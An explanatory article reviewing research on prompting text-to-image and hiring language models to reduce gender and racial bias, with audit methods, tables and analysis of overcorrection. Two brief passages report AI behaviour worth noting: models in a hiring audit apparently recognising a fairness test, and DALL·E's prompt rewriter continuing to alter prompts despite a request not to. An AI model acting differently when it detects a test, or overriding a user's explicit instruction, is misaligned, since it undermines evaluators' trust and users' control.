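# Can prompts remove demographic bias from generative models, and why do corrections overshoot?

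## What is demographic bias in a generative model, and how can a prompt act on it?

Generative models are AI systems trained on large collections of text or images to produce more of them. A language model writes text, and a text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description. Users steer both with a prompt, the text they type in. Demographic bias is a systematic lean toward or away from a group of people, most often by gender or race. For example, an image model may repeatedly draw a white man when asked for "a CEO", or a language model screening job applications may prefer one of two otherwise identical CVs because of the name at the top. The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "show diverse people" or "ignore race and gender".

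The pictures and the CVs are different problems, though, and they need different measures.

### Who appears and who gets picked

The CEO pictures raise the question of representation, meaning who the model depicts when the prompt doesn't specify. A single image can't be biased in this sense, but if two hundred requests for an engineer all return men, the model defaults to men. So researchers take a baseline prompt, which names no demographic attribute and includes no fairness instruction, run it many times, and count how often each group appears.

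*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured gender bias using 3,217 prompts about everyday activities, places, objects and jobs, each referring to "a person" without stating a gender. Five open models made 200 images for each prompt. Detection software found the people, and a second AI model labelled each cropped figure as male, female or unclear. Cropping keeps the background, such as a kitchen or a garage, from influencing the label. The team discarded images with nobody identifiable in them, or with both men and women, which left about 2.3 million. They then calculated the share of images showing women among those showing either gender. It was about 1% for construction jobs and 8% for car maintenance, against 88% for baby care and 96% for nursing jobs. Men were the default outside stereotypically feminine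 settings. The labels record perceived gender only as male or female, so this measure cannot detect non-binary people.

For the CVs, the question is whether the model makes the same decision about two people who differ only in race or gender. Comparing raw acceptance rates can't answer this, because real applicants differ in many other ways. The usual method is a matched-pair audit, which submits two profiles that are identical except for a demographic signal, typically the name, and compares the results.

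Economists built the method to study human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, trace it to a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up CVs and found that White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Gao and colleagues put language models in the employer's chair. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, with the same schooling, work history, age and gender within a pair and a distinctively White or distinctively Black name. An instruction cast the model as a hiring manager and asked for one word, yes or no. The result is a decision gap in percentage points:

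gap = (callback rate for White-coded names − callback rate for Black-coded names) × 100

Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers affect this number. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-coded candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-coded candidate did in 443. The difference is 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or +2.12 points. The model gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs, so the gap is nearly impossible to see in a handful of applications, though it would matter a great deal across millions.

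The method is limited because a name gives little information and suggests social class as well as race. Other signals can also matter. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which applies the audit design to medicine, cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models four identical applications under four names and asked for a ranking, with ties allowed. The models returned a tie every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, they named a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They may have tied the applications because they detected the test, or simply because the files were identical, since they also tied every set of files that differed only in a hobby or a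 neighbourhood. Either way, comparing identical files side by side reveals very little about preference. In rankings of files that did differ, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 positions, an effect comparable to or larger than any demographic effect in the study. Gao and colleagues avoid this list-order problem by showing the model one profile at a time.

### From words to an image

A prompt can only act on a model at the points where the model reads text, so it helps to know where those are. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write the workings of a recent text-to-image system in two lines:

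e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt and s is the system prompt, the developer's instructions, which the model reads before the user's request. The text module f turns both into e, an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that encodes the request. The generator g produces the image x from e and random noise ε. In the common diffusion design, the generator starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the embedding at each step. Because the noise differs from run to run, the same prompt gives a different face each time. The embedding and what the generator learned in training set the odds that the face is a woman's.

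An instruction can go in the user's prompt, which is the only place most users control, or in the system prompt. Older systems had no system prompt and encoded only what the user typed. Park and colleagues print the default system prompts of four newer models, and almost none of the wording concerns people. Qwen-Image's instructs the model to describe the colour, shape, texture and position of objects. SANA1.5's includes examples of expanded prompts, one of which adds "a diverse crowd of people in colorful clothing" to "a busy city street".

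Even bland wording of this kind seems to have some effect. When Park and colleagues deleted the system prompt, the text embeddings for neutral job titles became less gendered, and the images became slightly less skewed. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst, the average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5, so most of the skew must come from something other than the system prompt.

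The remaining entry point is prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands or changes the request before it reaches the generator. Commercial products do this routinely. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the main language model automatically revises prompts for its image tool, and developers can read the revised text in a separate field. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar step, on by default, for Imagen models. In its example, a short request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh, becomes a long paragraph with a white shirt, a bow tie and dramatic shadows.

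A rewriter that adds details the user never asked for, such as a bow tie, may also add a gender or an age when the subject is human. Park and colleagues had a small language model expand plain job titles. It turned "a credit analyst" into a young woman in her late twenties and added "his weathered face" to "a cab driver". Once those words are in the prompt, the generator has an explicit description to follow, so its own default for credit analysts hardly matters. A developer who wants more varied output can use the same step to add demographic terms on purpose.

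Hiring decisions involve fewer steps. The language model reads a system prompt and a user message, then writes its answer. An instruction about fairness can go in either the system prompt or the user message.

### Where the skew comes from

Training data accounts for much of a model's demographic bias, at least for gender in images. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and developers have used it and its larger successors to train well-known image models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled nearly 200 million human figures in the collection. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. For each of a long list of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the team then compared the share of women in training pictures whose captions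 contain the word with the share of women in pictures the image model Stable Diffusion generates for it. A linear fit to the training shares accounts for about 64% of the variation in the generated shares. The same comparison for race was inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared alongside people who were not white.

That 64% describes how well the data predict which categories lean which way. A model's leans could be predictable from the data and still be exaggerated. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance of occupations considerably. But training captions often state a person's gender and test prompts don't, and the amplification shrank drastically once the researchers allowed for such mismatches.

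Some of what remains may come from guidance, a setting that makes an image fit its prompt more closely by pushing it away from what the model would draw with no prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports that guidance inflates the majority gender more often, and by more, in mostly male occupations than in mostly female ones. The proposed reason is that the two models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, lean female with an empty prompt, so pushing away from the empty prompt pushes toward men. When the empty prompt was shifted toward male to test this, the asymmetry narrowed from 3.8 to 0.3 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2.

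### Three kinds of instruction

A diversity instruction asks a model to vary the people it depicts without saying who should appear in each output. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) used the baseline prompt "A CEO in an office" and a longer version that added, among other things, "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". A counter-stereotype prompt names a group that the model would not show by default, as in "a female engineer". An anti-bias instruction tells a model to disregard an attribute when judging people. A typical wording would be "do not take the applicant's race or gender into account". The hiring prompt used by Gao and colleagues has no such instruction, so their results show how models behave under a baseline prompt.

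Any of these can come from the user or the developer. For images, *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes methods that append descriptors or diversity phrases to the prompt, and newer methods that use a language model to rewrite it. Someone looking at the picture usually can't tell how the words got into the prompt.

The prompt "a female engineer" succeeds if every picture shows a woman, but a diversity instruction that produces the same pictures has failed. Judging an instruction therefore requires a target, meaning the distribution or gap that counts as unbiased. For images, the target might be equal shares of each group or their shares in the actual workforce, and people disagree about which to use. For a matched pair, the target is normally a gap of zero.

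### Why the sign matters

With a target in hand, demographic skew is a subtraction:

skew = observed share − target

If the group is women and the target is 50%, a model that draws no women has a skew of −50 percentage points, and a model that draws only women has a skew of +50. Without the sign, both are 50, and many published scores leave it out. The bias score of Park and colleagues, for example, measures how far a set of images is from equal shares, so a set of only men and a set of only women score the same. Such a score can show that a remedy brought the output closer to parity, but not that it took women from absent to universal, because the score is the same in both cases.

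Signed skews can cancel when averaged. If a model's nurses are 96% women and its construction workers are 1% women, the average is 48.5%, a skew of −1.5 points. A reader who saw only that average would think the model was fair, even though it segregates these jobs almost completely by gender. It is safer to keep the signed skew for each prompt separately and average only the absolute values.

For decisions, the target gap is zero, so the gap is already a signed skew. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of +2.12 means the model favoured White-coded names. A gap of −2.12 would mean it favoured Black-coded names by the same amount.

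A correction is an overcorrection if it moves the result past the target and reverses the skew. Four results from Raza and colleagues, measured here against a 50% target, show what does and doesn't count as overcorrection.

| Model and subject | Women, baseline prompt | Women, diversity instruction | Skew before | Skew after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, software engineers | 0% | 43% | −50 | −7 |
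| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, CEOs | 0% | 60% | −50 | +10 |
| Grok-2 Image, CEOs | 0% | 100% | −50 | +50 |
| DALL·E 3, CEOs | 70% | 100% | +20 | +50 |

FLUX.1-dev stopped just short of the target. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo went past it, but its distance from the target fell from 50 points to 10. Grok-2 went from no women to no men, so its distance from the target did not shrink. Both results are overcorrection, but the instruction reduced the bias in Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and only swapped the excluded group in Grok-2. DALL·E 3's result is not overcorrection, because its CEOs were already mostly women and the instruction increased that skew.

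An overshoot still reduces the skew if the new share is closer to the target than the baseline was. For a baseline share p and a target t, the skew is fully reversed at 2t − p, where the share is as far from the target as it was at the start, but on the other side. With a target of 50% women, a model that starts at 0% reaches that point at 100%, so any overshoot short of an all-female result is some improvement. A model that starts at 30% reaches it at 70%.

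Raza and colleagues made only ten images per condition. A model that draws women half the time would produce six or more women in ten images about 38% of the time, so Turbo's small overshoot may be chance. It would produce ten out of ten, as Grok-2 did, only about once in a thousand tries, so chance is a poor explanation for that result.

Changing the target can also change the verdict, even if the pictures stay the same. Suppose someone argues that 30% of the CEOs pictured should be women. Turbo's skew then goes from −30 to +30, and the mild overshoot counts as a full reversal.

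Some papers use "overcorrection" more loosely. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses "prosocial overcorrection" to describe hiring models that favour non-White candidates over White ones after reading a job advertisement in inclusive language. This describes the direction of a gap, but under the definition here it would count as overcorrection only if the same model had favoured White candidates before the correction, which takes a second measurement to establish.

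## What happens when image models are told to be diverse?

Early results were somewhat encouraging. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) took prompts such as "a photo of a police officer" and added "if all individuals can be a police officer irrespective of their gender". The added clause states a principle rather than describing a person, and it wasn't obvious that a model trained on pictures and captions would respond to it. They tested three open models of the time, minDALL·E, DALL·E-mini and Stable Diffusion, and scored each from 0 (as many men as women in every profession) to 1 (only one gender in each profession).

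By human labels, the score fell from 1 to 0.63 for DALL·E-mini and from 0.82 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion, but rose slightly for minDALL·E, from 0.50 to 0.56. With an automatic labeller that covered more professions, the score improved for all three models. When the team removed "irrespective of their gender" from the clause, DALL·E-mini went back to drawing police officers as men.

Most of the problems that later studies ran into were already visible. With the clause, Stable Diffusion drew more women than men as police officers, so the skew reversed. Many of its pictures also showed several people, and the annotators couldn't assign those a gender. The average number of good images per profession, meaning ones that showed a recognisable person and fitted the prompt, dropped from 8.5 to 3. A clause unrelated to gender, "if honesty is the best policy", lowered Stable Diffusion's score to 0.53,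 further than the clause about gender did. The human labels covered only two professions, doctor and police officer, so some of this is probably noise. Bansal and colleagues wrote that they weren't arguing for the method as a practical way to reduce bias.

### Five models, one instruction

Three years later Raza and colleagues ran a more direct test on five newer models. Their baseline prompts were short scenes, such as "A nurse at work" or "A teacher in a classroom". The controlled prompts added "Depict a single person." to each scene, followed by "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch; avoid stereotypes; realistic style." Each model made ten images per prompt. Four annotators labelled the perceived gender and race of the people in the images, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

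The wording asks for diversity across a batch, but the sample code in the paper requests one image at a time. A model that receives each request separately has no record of the other nine pictures, so it can't balance the batch and can only change the odds of what each picture shows. The wording also asks for a single person, which rules out the group scenes that Stable Diffusion had produced for Bansal and colleagues.

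The table gives the percentage of images showing women, without and with the instruction.

| Model | CEO | Software engineer | Athlete | Teacher | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 90 → 71 | 70 → 60 | 30 → 29 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 0 → 90 | 40 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 40 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 0 → 43 | 40 → 22 | 90 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
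| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 10 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

These results follow no obvious rule. Grok-2 replaced every male CEO and software engineer with a woman but left nine out of ten athletes male. Turbo made every athlete female but showed both men and women as CEOs. FLUX.1-dev drew fewer female CEOs with the diversity instruction than without it.

Across all 25 combinations, the instruction raised the share of women from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split barely changed, from 37.0 to 36.6 percentage points. Ten images from a perfectly balanced model would be about 12 points off on average by chance. Eight combinations moved closer to an even split, eight moved further away, and nine stayed at the same distance.

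Teachers and nurses account for much of this. At baseline, every model except DALL·E 3 drew them as women at least 90% of the time, so in eight combinations of model and occupation, more diversity would have meant adding men. With the diversity instruction, seven of the eight produced only women. The exception was Imagen 4's nurses, who went from 100% women to 40%.

Unlike the other models, DALL·E 3 drew mostly female CEOs and mostly male nurses at baseline. This may not be a true baseline, because OpenAI rewrites the prompt before the model draws anything. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the prompt "a scientist", with DALL·E drawing 76% women and three other models drawing between 0% and 32%. The rewriting continued even when the prompt included a request to leave it unmodified.

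### Race changed even more than gender

Raza and colleagues sorted race into three perceived categories, Asian, Black and white, and left rarer labels out of the percentages. When Stable Diffusion XL Turbo was told to be diverse, its nurses went from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian. Its software engineers became less diverse, going from 20% Asian, 50% Black and 30% white to all Black. Nobody in the images Turbo made with the instruction was classified as white.

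Imagen 4 changed almost as much. The white share of its images, averaged over the five occupations, fell from 66% to 8%, so a strong default lean evidently doesn't prevent a large swing the other way. A much larger audit supports the idea that this family of models leans white by default. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared generated images with public demographic data and found that Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell did.

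Across all five models, the white share dropped from 56% to 15%. If the target is a third for each category, this was an overcorrection, from about 23 points above the target to about 18 below, though the share ended slightly closer to the target than it began. Some results were good. FLUX.1-dev's software engineers went from 70% white, with no Black people, to an even split into thirds. DALL·E 3's CEOs went from 80% Asian to 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white.

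### What ten images can establish

Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests, and ten images are few. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. If a model draws a woman with probability p each time, the chance of ten men in a row is (1 − p)^10. A 95% interval leaves out the values of p that would make the observed result too unlikely, with a cut-off of 2.5% on each side. For a set with no women, the upper end of the interval is where

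(1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

A model that drew no women in ten tries might therefore draw them as much as 31% of the time, and one that drew ten women might draw them as little as 69% of the time. Results in the middle are even less certain. Five out of ten fits any true share from 19% to 81%, so the even split among Imagen 4's CEOs at baseline is weak evidence that the model is balanced.

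The change in Grok-2's CEOs passes this test easily, because the intervals before and after the instruction are far apart. If the instruction had no effect, a random split of ten men and ten women into two sets of ten would put all the men in one set and all the women in the other about once in 92,000 tries.

The drop in FLUX.1-dev's share of female CEOs, from 56% to 33%, could easily be due to chance. A share of 56% isn't possible with ten images, so it must be five out of nine, probably because one image fell outside the categories the researchers counted. The 33% share with the instruction would be three out of nine, or two out of six. Five out of nine fits a true share between 21% and 86%, and three out of nine fits one between 7% and 70%. If the instruction did nothing, a gap at least this wide would still turn up about 64% of the time. On the same assumption, a change at least as large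 as DALL·E 3's rise from seven female CEOs out of ten to ten out of ten would turn up about one time in five.

Running the same kind of comparison (Fisher's exact test) on every combination leaves seven changes that are hard to put down to luck:

- Grok-2's CEOs and software engineers
- Turbo's CEOs and athletes
- Imagen 4's software engineers, athletes and nurses

Six of those seven moved toward women. Most individual figures in the table are weak evidence because the samples are small, but the overall shift toward women still holds.

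*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 8,000 images, using only neutral prompts. Its sample of 100 images per occupation would give a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The average distance from an even gender split was 28.9 points in the oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 29.1 in the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The two models in between were worse. Waiting for a newer model was therefore no substitute for a correction, at least in this family.

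### Almost any change of wording has an effect

The table also does not isolate the effect of asking for diversity. The controlled prompt added "Depict a single person" and "realistic style" as well, and even seemingly neutral words can change the numbers substantially.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) audited two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. Each model generated 400 photorealistic images for each of four prompts that mean the same thing to most readers: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". GPT Image 1.5 drew women in 0.8% of the images for "a human being", 8% for "an individual", 36% for "a person" and 72.5% for "someone". Changing the wording, without adding any demographic content, moved the share of women by more than 70 percentage points, more than most of the changes in the study by Raza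 and colleagues. Gemini drew women in 86.5% to 99.5% of the images, depending on the prompt.

Gupta and Brown saw a milder version. They measured how much the share of men varied across five neutral templates, including "a headshot of a nurse" and "a person working as a nurse". The typical spread was 9.6 percentage points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest. With 20 images per template, much of that spread could be chance.

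A test of a diversity instruction needs a placebo, such as extra words of similar length that have nothing to do with diversity. Bansal and colleagues included one, a clause about honesty, and it sometimes had as much effect as the real instruction. Raza and colleagues did not include one. Random rewording doesn't explain their main result, because it should shift the images of some jobs toward men and others toward women, and the clear changes went almost entirely one way. But without a placebo, the size of any single change is hard to interpret.

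The effect of wording also differs by attribute. In early 2026, after years of public argument over diversity in image generators, the classifier labeled about 96% of the people in Balestrio's images as white, and the choice of noun changed that share little. But the study deliberately left out diversity instructions, as did Gupta and Brown, so how current image models respond to them is still mostly a guess based on older models.

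### Larger tests of a fixed instruction

Park and colleagues tested a fairness instruction on a larger scale, and put it in the system prompt instead of the user's request. A language model wrote one general instruction about fairness without seeing the user's prompt or being asked to think about likely biases. That instruction then replaced the default system prompt for 256 plain job titles, with ten images each. Their bias score averages over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and a lower score is better.

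| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |

The fairness instruction made both models more skewed than their ordinary system prompts did. In the text, Park and colleagues discuss only the increase for SANA1.5, but the increase for Qwen-Image is larger. Both models were also less skewed with no system prompt than with the fairness instruction.

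The differences are small and come from a single run with fixed random seeds, and the score doesn't show the direction of the bias. Still, 2,560 images per condition is a much larger sample than ten, and the instruction brought no apparent improvement. Rewriting the user's prompt instead of the system prompt also had little effect, lowering the score to 0.850 on Qwen-Image and raising it to 0.862 on SANA1.5. One rewrite changed "A doctor" to "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which calls for variety in the surroundings but not in the doctor. Writing a new system prompt for each request did lower the scores on both models.

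In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's video generator to make 30 short clips for each of 17 occupations and seven prizes. They then repeated the test with an extra sentence in the prompt: "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." To measure which way any bias ran, they converted the clips into embeddings and checked whether these were closer to reference clips of men or of women, and of white or of Black Americans.

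The instruction to avoid stereotypes doesn't mention women or Black people, but it shifted the clips toward both, whatever the starting point. This reduced the skew for jobs that leaned male or white, such as engineer and lawyer. Clips of nurses and elementary school teachers already leaned female and became more so. Clips for the Nobel Peace Prize also leaned slightly female, and the effect size went from −0.10 to −0.23 or −0.26, depending on the wording. Janitors, postal workers and security guards went from a slight white lean to a Black one, which strengthened the association between Black people and low-paid service work.

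The zero point of this measure isn't reliable, however, because clothing and other props influence the embeddings. For doctors, engineers and software developers, the measure showed at most a moderate male lean, even though human viewers saw men in more than 27 of the 30 clips. A set of clips that scores near zero can therefore still be almost entirely male. The direction of the shift is better supported than any claim about whether the clips ended up mostly male or mostly female. The shift went in the same direction as in the study by Raza and colleagues, but with a different kind of generator and a vaguer instruction.

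### Changing the scene and keeping the person

The best results for prompting come from a method that tailors the wording to each picture. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, tested it on DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core with 100 prompts about nationalities, occupations and adjectives, such as "a photo of a Bangladeshi person" or "a photo of a rude person". GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about stereotypes in the first pictures. It then wrote a longer prompt intended to remove the stereotypes it had found, and the image models generated new pictures from that prompt.

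The share of questions answered "yes" fell by 61% for nationalities (from 0.36 to 0.14), 69% for occupations (from 0.35 to 0.11) and 51% for adjectives (from 0.37 to 0.18). GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and marked the results, so the test is somewhat circular. But two of the researchers checked a sample of 90 image sets and agreed with its answers about 88% of the time, and its accuracy was similar before and after the rewrite.

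The more serious problem is that the score mostly measures things other than gender and race. Of the nine questions about occupations, one concerns gender and one concerns race, while the others cover things like clothing, background, props and gestures. Images can improve on most of these questions and still show the same kind of person, which happened repeatedly. Dietitians were all women before and after, and the main change was a public setting. The musician was still a Black man with a guitar, but at a concert instead of in a studio. Images of "a furious person" gained some racial variety but still showed only men. For "a CEO", a mixed group around a conference table replaced the lone white man, a change that the instruction "Depict a single person" had ruled out in the other study.

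The 69% cut is consistent with the failures elsewhere because the method was much better at changing the surroundings than the main figure. Gender stereotypes in the occupation images fell from 17.8% to 8.1% by GPT-4o's count, but the method would not have helped someone who wants schoolchildren to see male dietitians.

The images also lost some of their meaning. The rewritten prompt for "a Bangladeshi person" described someone confident and smartly dressed in an urban environment, and city skylines and corporate offices replaced the markets and villages of the first images. This avoids a cliché about poverty, but it makes the images less recognisably Bangladeshi. For "a felon", the stereotype score fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new images no longer clearly showed a felon.

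Barve and colleagues also interviewed 17 participants in the United States, recruited through Reddit, about which images they preferred. Each participant compared nine pairs of image sets without being told which method had produced them. Of the 153 choices, 72 went to the rewritten version and 66 to the original, with 15 undecided. With so few participants, that difference is too small to show a preference for either version.

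The interviews suggest why. Participants said they valued diversity, but often described the stereotype when saying what they expected to see. One imagined a Bangladeshi person with facial hair and dark skin, and was disappointed that the pictures of "a beautiful person" included no men. Another found that the original, mostly Western set matched their idea of beauty, but changed their mind after seeing the more varied one. Participants often chose the pictures that felt more relatable or looked better, even when those were less accurate.

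## Why is asking for the opposite of a stereotype often not enough?

A user who keeps getting male engineers can ask for "a female engineer". This counter-stereotype prompt is clearer than a request for diversity because it states who should appear, but it solves a smaller problem. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) distinguishes two failures of image models: drawing the wrong gender when the prompt specifies one, and drawing mostly one gender when the prompt says only "a person". Adding "female" avoids the second failure for that one request, but it doesn't change the model's default, so other users who ask for "an engineer" will still get mostly men.

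Suppose a fraction q of users ask for a woman, the model always complies, and everyone else gets the default share of women, p. The overall share of women is then

q + (1 − q) × p

In a small test by Raza and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev drew no women among its software engineers. If the model never draws a woman unless asked, and one user in twenty asks for one, 5% of the pictures will show a woman. Equal shares would require half of all users to ask.

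Even in the picture it does change, the prompt settles only the attribute it names.

### Naming one attribute can narrow the others

Park and colleagues built a benchmark, CompBias, that shows what happens to the rest. It has 1,024 prompts, covering 256 job titles at four levels of detail. Eight image models drew ten pictures for each prompt, and an AI model called InternVL3 judged the pictures for bias. The table shows the bias scores averaged over six of the models, again on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst.

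| Prompt level | Example | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | "A botanist" | 0.811 |
| Job title and one attribute | "An Asian botanist" | 0.834 |
| Job title, attribute and action | "An Asian botanist is listening to music" | 0.843 |
| Long description written by a language model | A paragraph about the botanist | 0.862 |

The important comparison is between the first two rows, which cover the same jobs with prompts that differ by about one word. The scoring leaves out whatever attribute the prompt names, because otherwise "a female engineer" would count as badly skewed on gender just because the output matched the prompt. Any increase therefore has to come from attributes the prompt didn't mention.

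The score rose in all six models except FLUX.1 Kontext. In the two models with a published breakdown, most of the increase was in the ethnicity score, which rose from 0.773 to 0.881 in SANA1.5 and from 0.725 to 0.828 in Qwen-Image. The scores for age and appearance fell slightly in both. So a word like "female" or "young" made the people in the pictures less ethnically varied.

In an example from Park and colleagues, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. This alone proves little, since the same model might draw white civil engineers even without the word "female". The comparison across 256 jobs is better evidence, though the average increase is only 0.024 and the score doesn't show which ethnic group gained.

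The other two rows are harder to interpret. Adding an action raised the score in four models and lowered it in two. The long descriptions start again from the bare job title instead of building on the third row. The language model that wrote them also sometimes added a gender or an age.

### Setting, clothing and role

Stereotypes also survive in parts of the picture unrelated to the person's body. The best-known examples come from *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), in which Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues tried to counter Stable Diffusion's associations by writing the opposite into the prompt.

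The model drew "a poor person" with dark skin. When the prompt was changed to "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, and some now had blue eyes. "A white terrorist" often had the long beard that the model gave terrorists by default. For "an African man and his fancy house", the model drew a simple hut or a broken-down building, and changing "fancy house" to "mansion" didn't help. For "a wealthy African man and his house", it put the man in a suit but still drew the same kind of house.

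A lack of photographs doesn't fully explain the failure, because a Google image search for an African man and his mansion found a man in opulent African clothes in front of an ornate house. Such pictures may still have been rare in the training data, and a model trained mostly on images that show two things together may have trouble generating one without the other.

Adding the vaguer phrase "from diverse cultures" produced more varied images of software developers and flight attendants. But the faces generated for "exotic" or "terrorist" still had darker skin and features associated with non-white or Middle Eastern people. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model associated "diverse" with being different from white Americans.

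These results come from 2022 models. Bianchi and colleagues also deliberately picked striking cases and described most of the failures in words rather than reporting rates. Newer models can change a setting when the prompt spells it out, as they did for Barve and colleagues, so the mansion problem is probably much rarer now.

However, following the prompt more closely doesn't remove bias in what the prompt leaves out. In the CompBias tests, newer designs that use a language model to read the prompt matched the text more closely than older designs did, but they also had more demographic skew at all four levels of detail. The designs differ in many other ways, so the language model may not be the cause, but the tests showed no sign that skew disappears as models get better at following prompts.

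### A second person in the picture

When a picture shows two people, the model also has to assign the requested trait and role to the same person. Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL·E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", but the visibly disabled people in the pictures appeared to be listening to someone else in charge. When "blonde" replaced "disabled" in the prompt, the pictures showed the woman leading the meeting.

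Methods for removing bias can cause similar mix-ups. *How Bias Binds* (2025) tested several on prompts that combine a person with other elements and found that the methods mixed attributes. This was clearest for doctors, who ended up looking much like assistants.

Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, ran the most systematic test of pairs. They took 20 stereotypically male jobs and 20 stereotypically female ones, and asked DALL·E 3 for one of each in the same picture, such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". For comparison, they also requested three images of each job alone. Human annotators labelled each figure as masculine or feminine. The stereotype score is the percentage of figures that match the stereotype minus the percentage that don't, so 0 is balanced and 100 is completely stereotyped.

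| | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male jobs | −30 | 50 |
| Stereotypically female jobs | 50 | 45 |
| Overall | 10 | 47 |

DALL·E 3's overall score of 10 makes it look nearly fair when it draws one person, but only because two large skews cancel out. The model drew mostly women in both groups of jobs, about 65% in stereotypically male jobs (a score of −30) and about 75% in stereotypically female ones (a score of 50). When it drew two people, men made up about 75% of those in the male jobs, while the share of women in the female jobs hardly changed, so whatever pushed the model toward women in single portraits did not carry over to pairs.

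None of these prompts names a gender, so the test shows the model reverting to a default rather than giving a named attribute to the wrong person. The finding still matters to someone who asks for "a female CEO and an assistant". That prompt specifies the CEO's gender but leaves the assistant's to the default, which leans heavily female in this kind of picture.

Wan and Chang also tried adding a fairness clause, adapted from Bansal and colleagues, which says that anyone can hold either job regardless of gender. For the ten most stereotyped jobs, the score dropped from 92 to 26. In a separate set of pictures showing a senior and a junior person from the same field, it went from 19 to −11, so women now got the senior role more often than men. This is an overcorrection, although −11 is closer to balance than 19. The original set had only 216 images, and for a sample that small, −11 is near the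 limit of what chance could produce.

All of this evidence comes from one model that is no longer current. Stable Diffusion 2 was unusable for the test because it failed to draw two people in most of the images.

### The system prompt underneath

A user who writes "a female engineer" controls only part of the text that the model reads. In newer systems, the developer's system prompt comes first, and Park and colleagues examined how it affects the request before image generation begins.

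They first looked at the text embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of words such as "man" and "his" to get a male reference point, m, and did the same with female words to get f. For the embedding o of a job title, the lean is

B(o) = cos(m, o) − cos(f, o)

where cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A positive B means that the job title sits closer to the male words. With the default system prompt, the similarity to male words averaged 0.712 and the similarity to female words 0.682, a male lean of 0.030. Without it the figures were 0.705 and 0.692, a lean of 0.013. The job titles named no gender in either case.

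Park and colleagues also turned these numbers into words. The part of the system that reads the prompt is a language model, so it can write out its interpretation of a plain job title. Its descriptions often contained gendered words, but far fewer without the system prompt. Across the job titles, the demographics in this decoded text matched those in the finished images 64% of the time.

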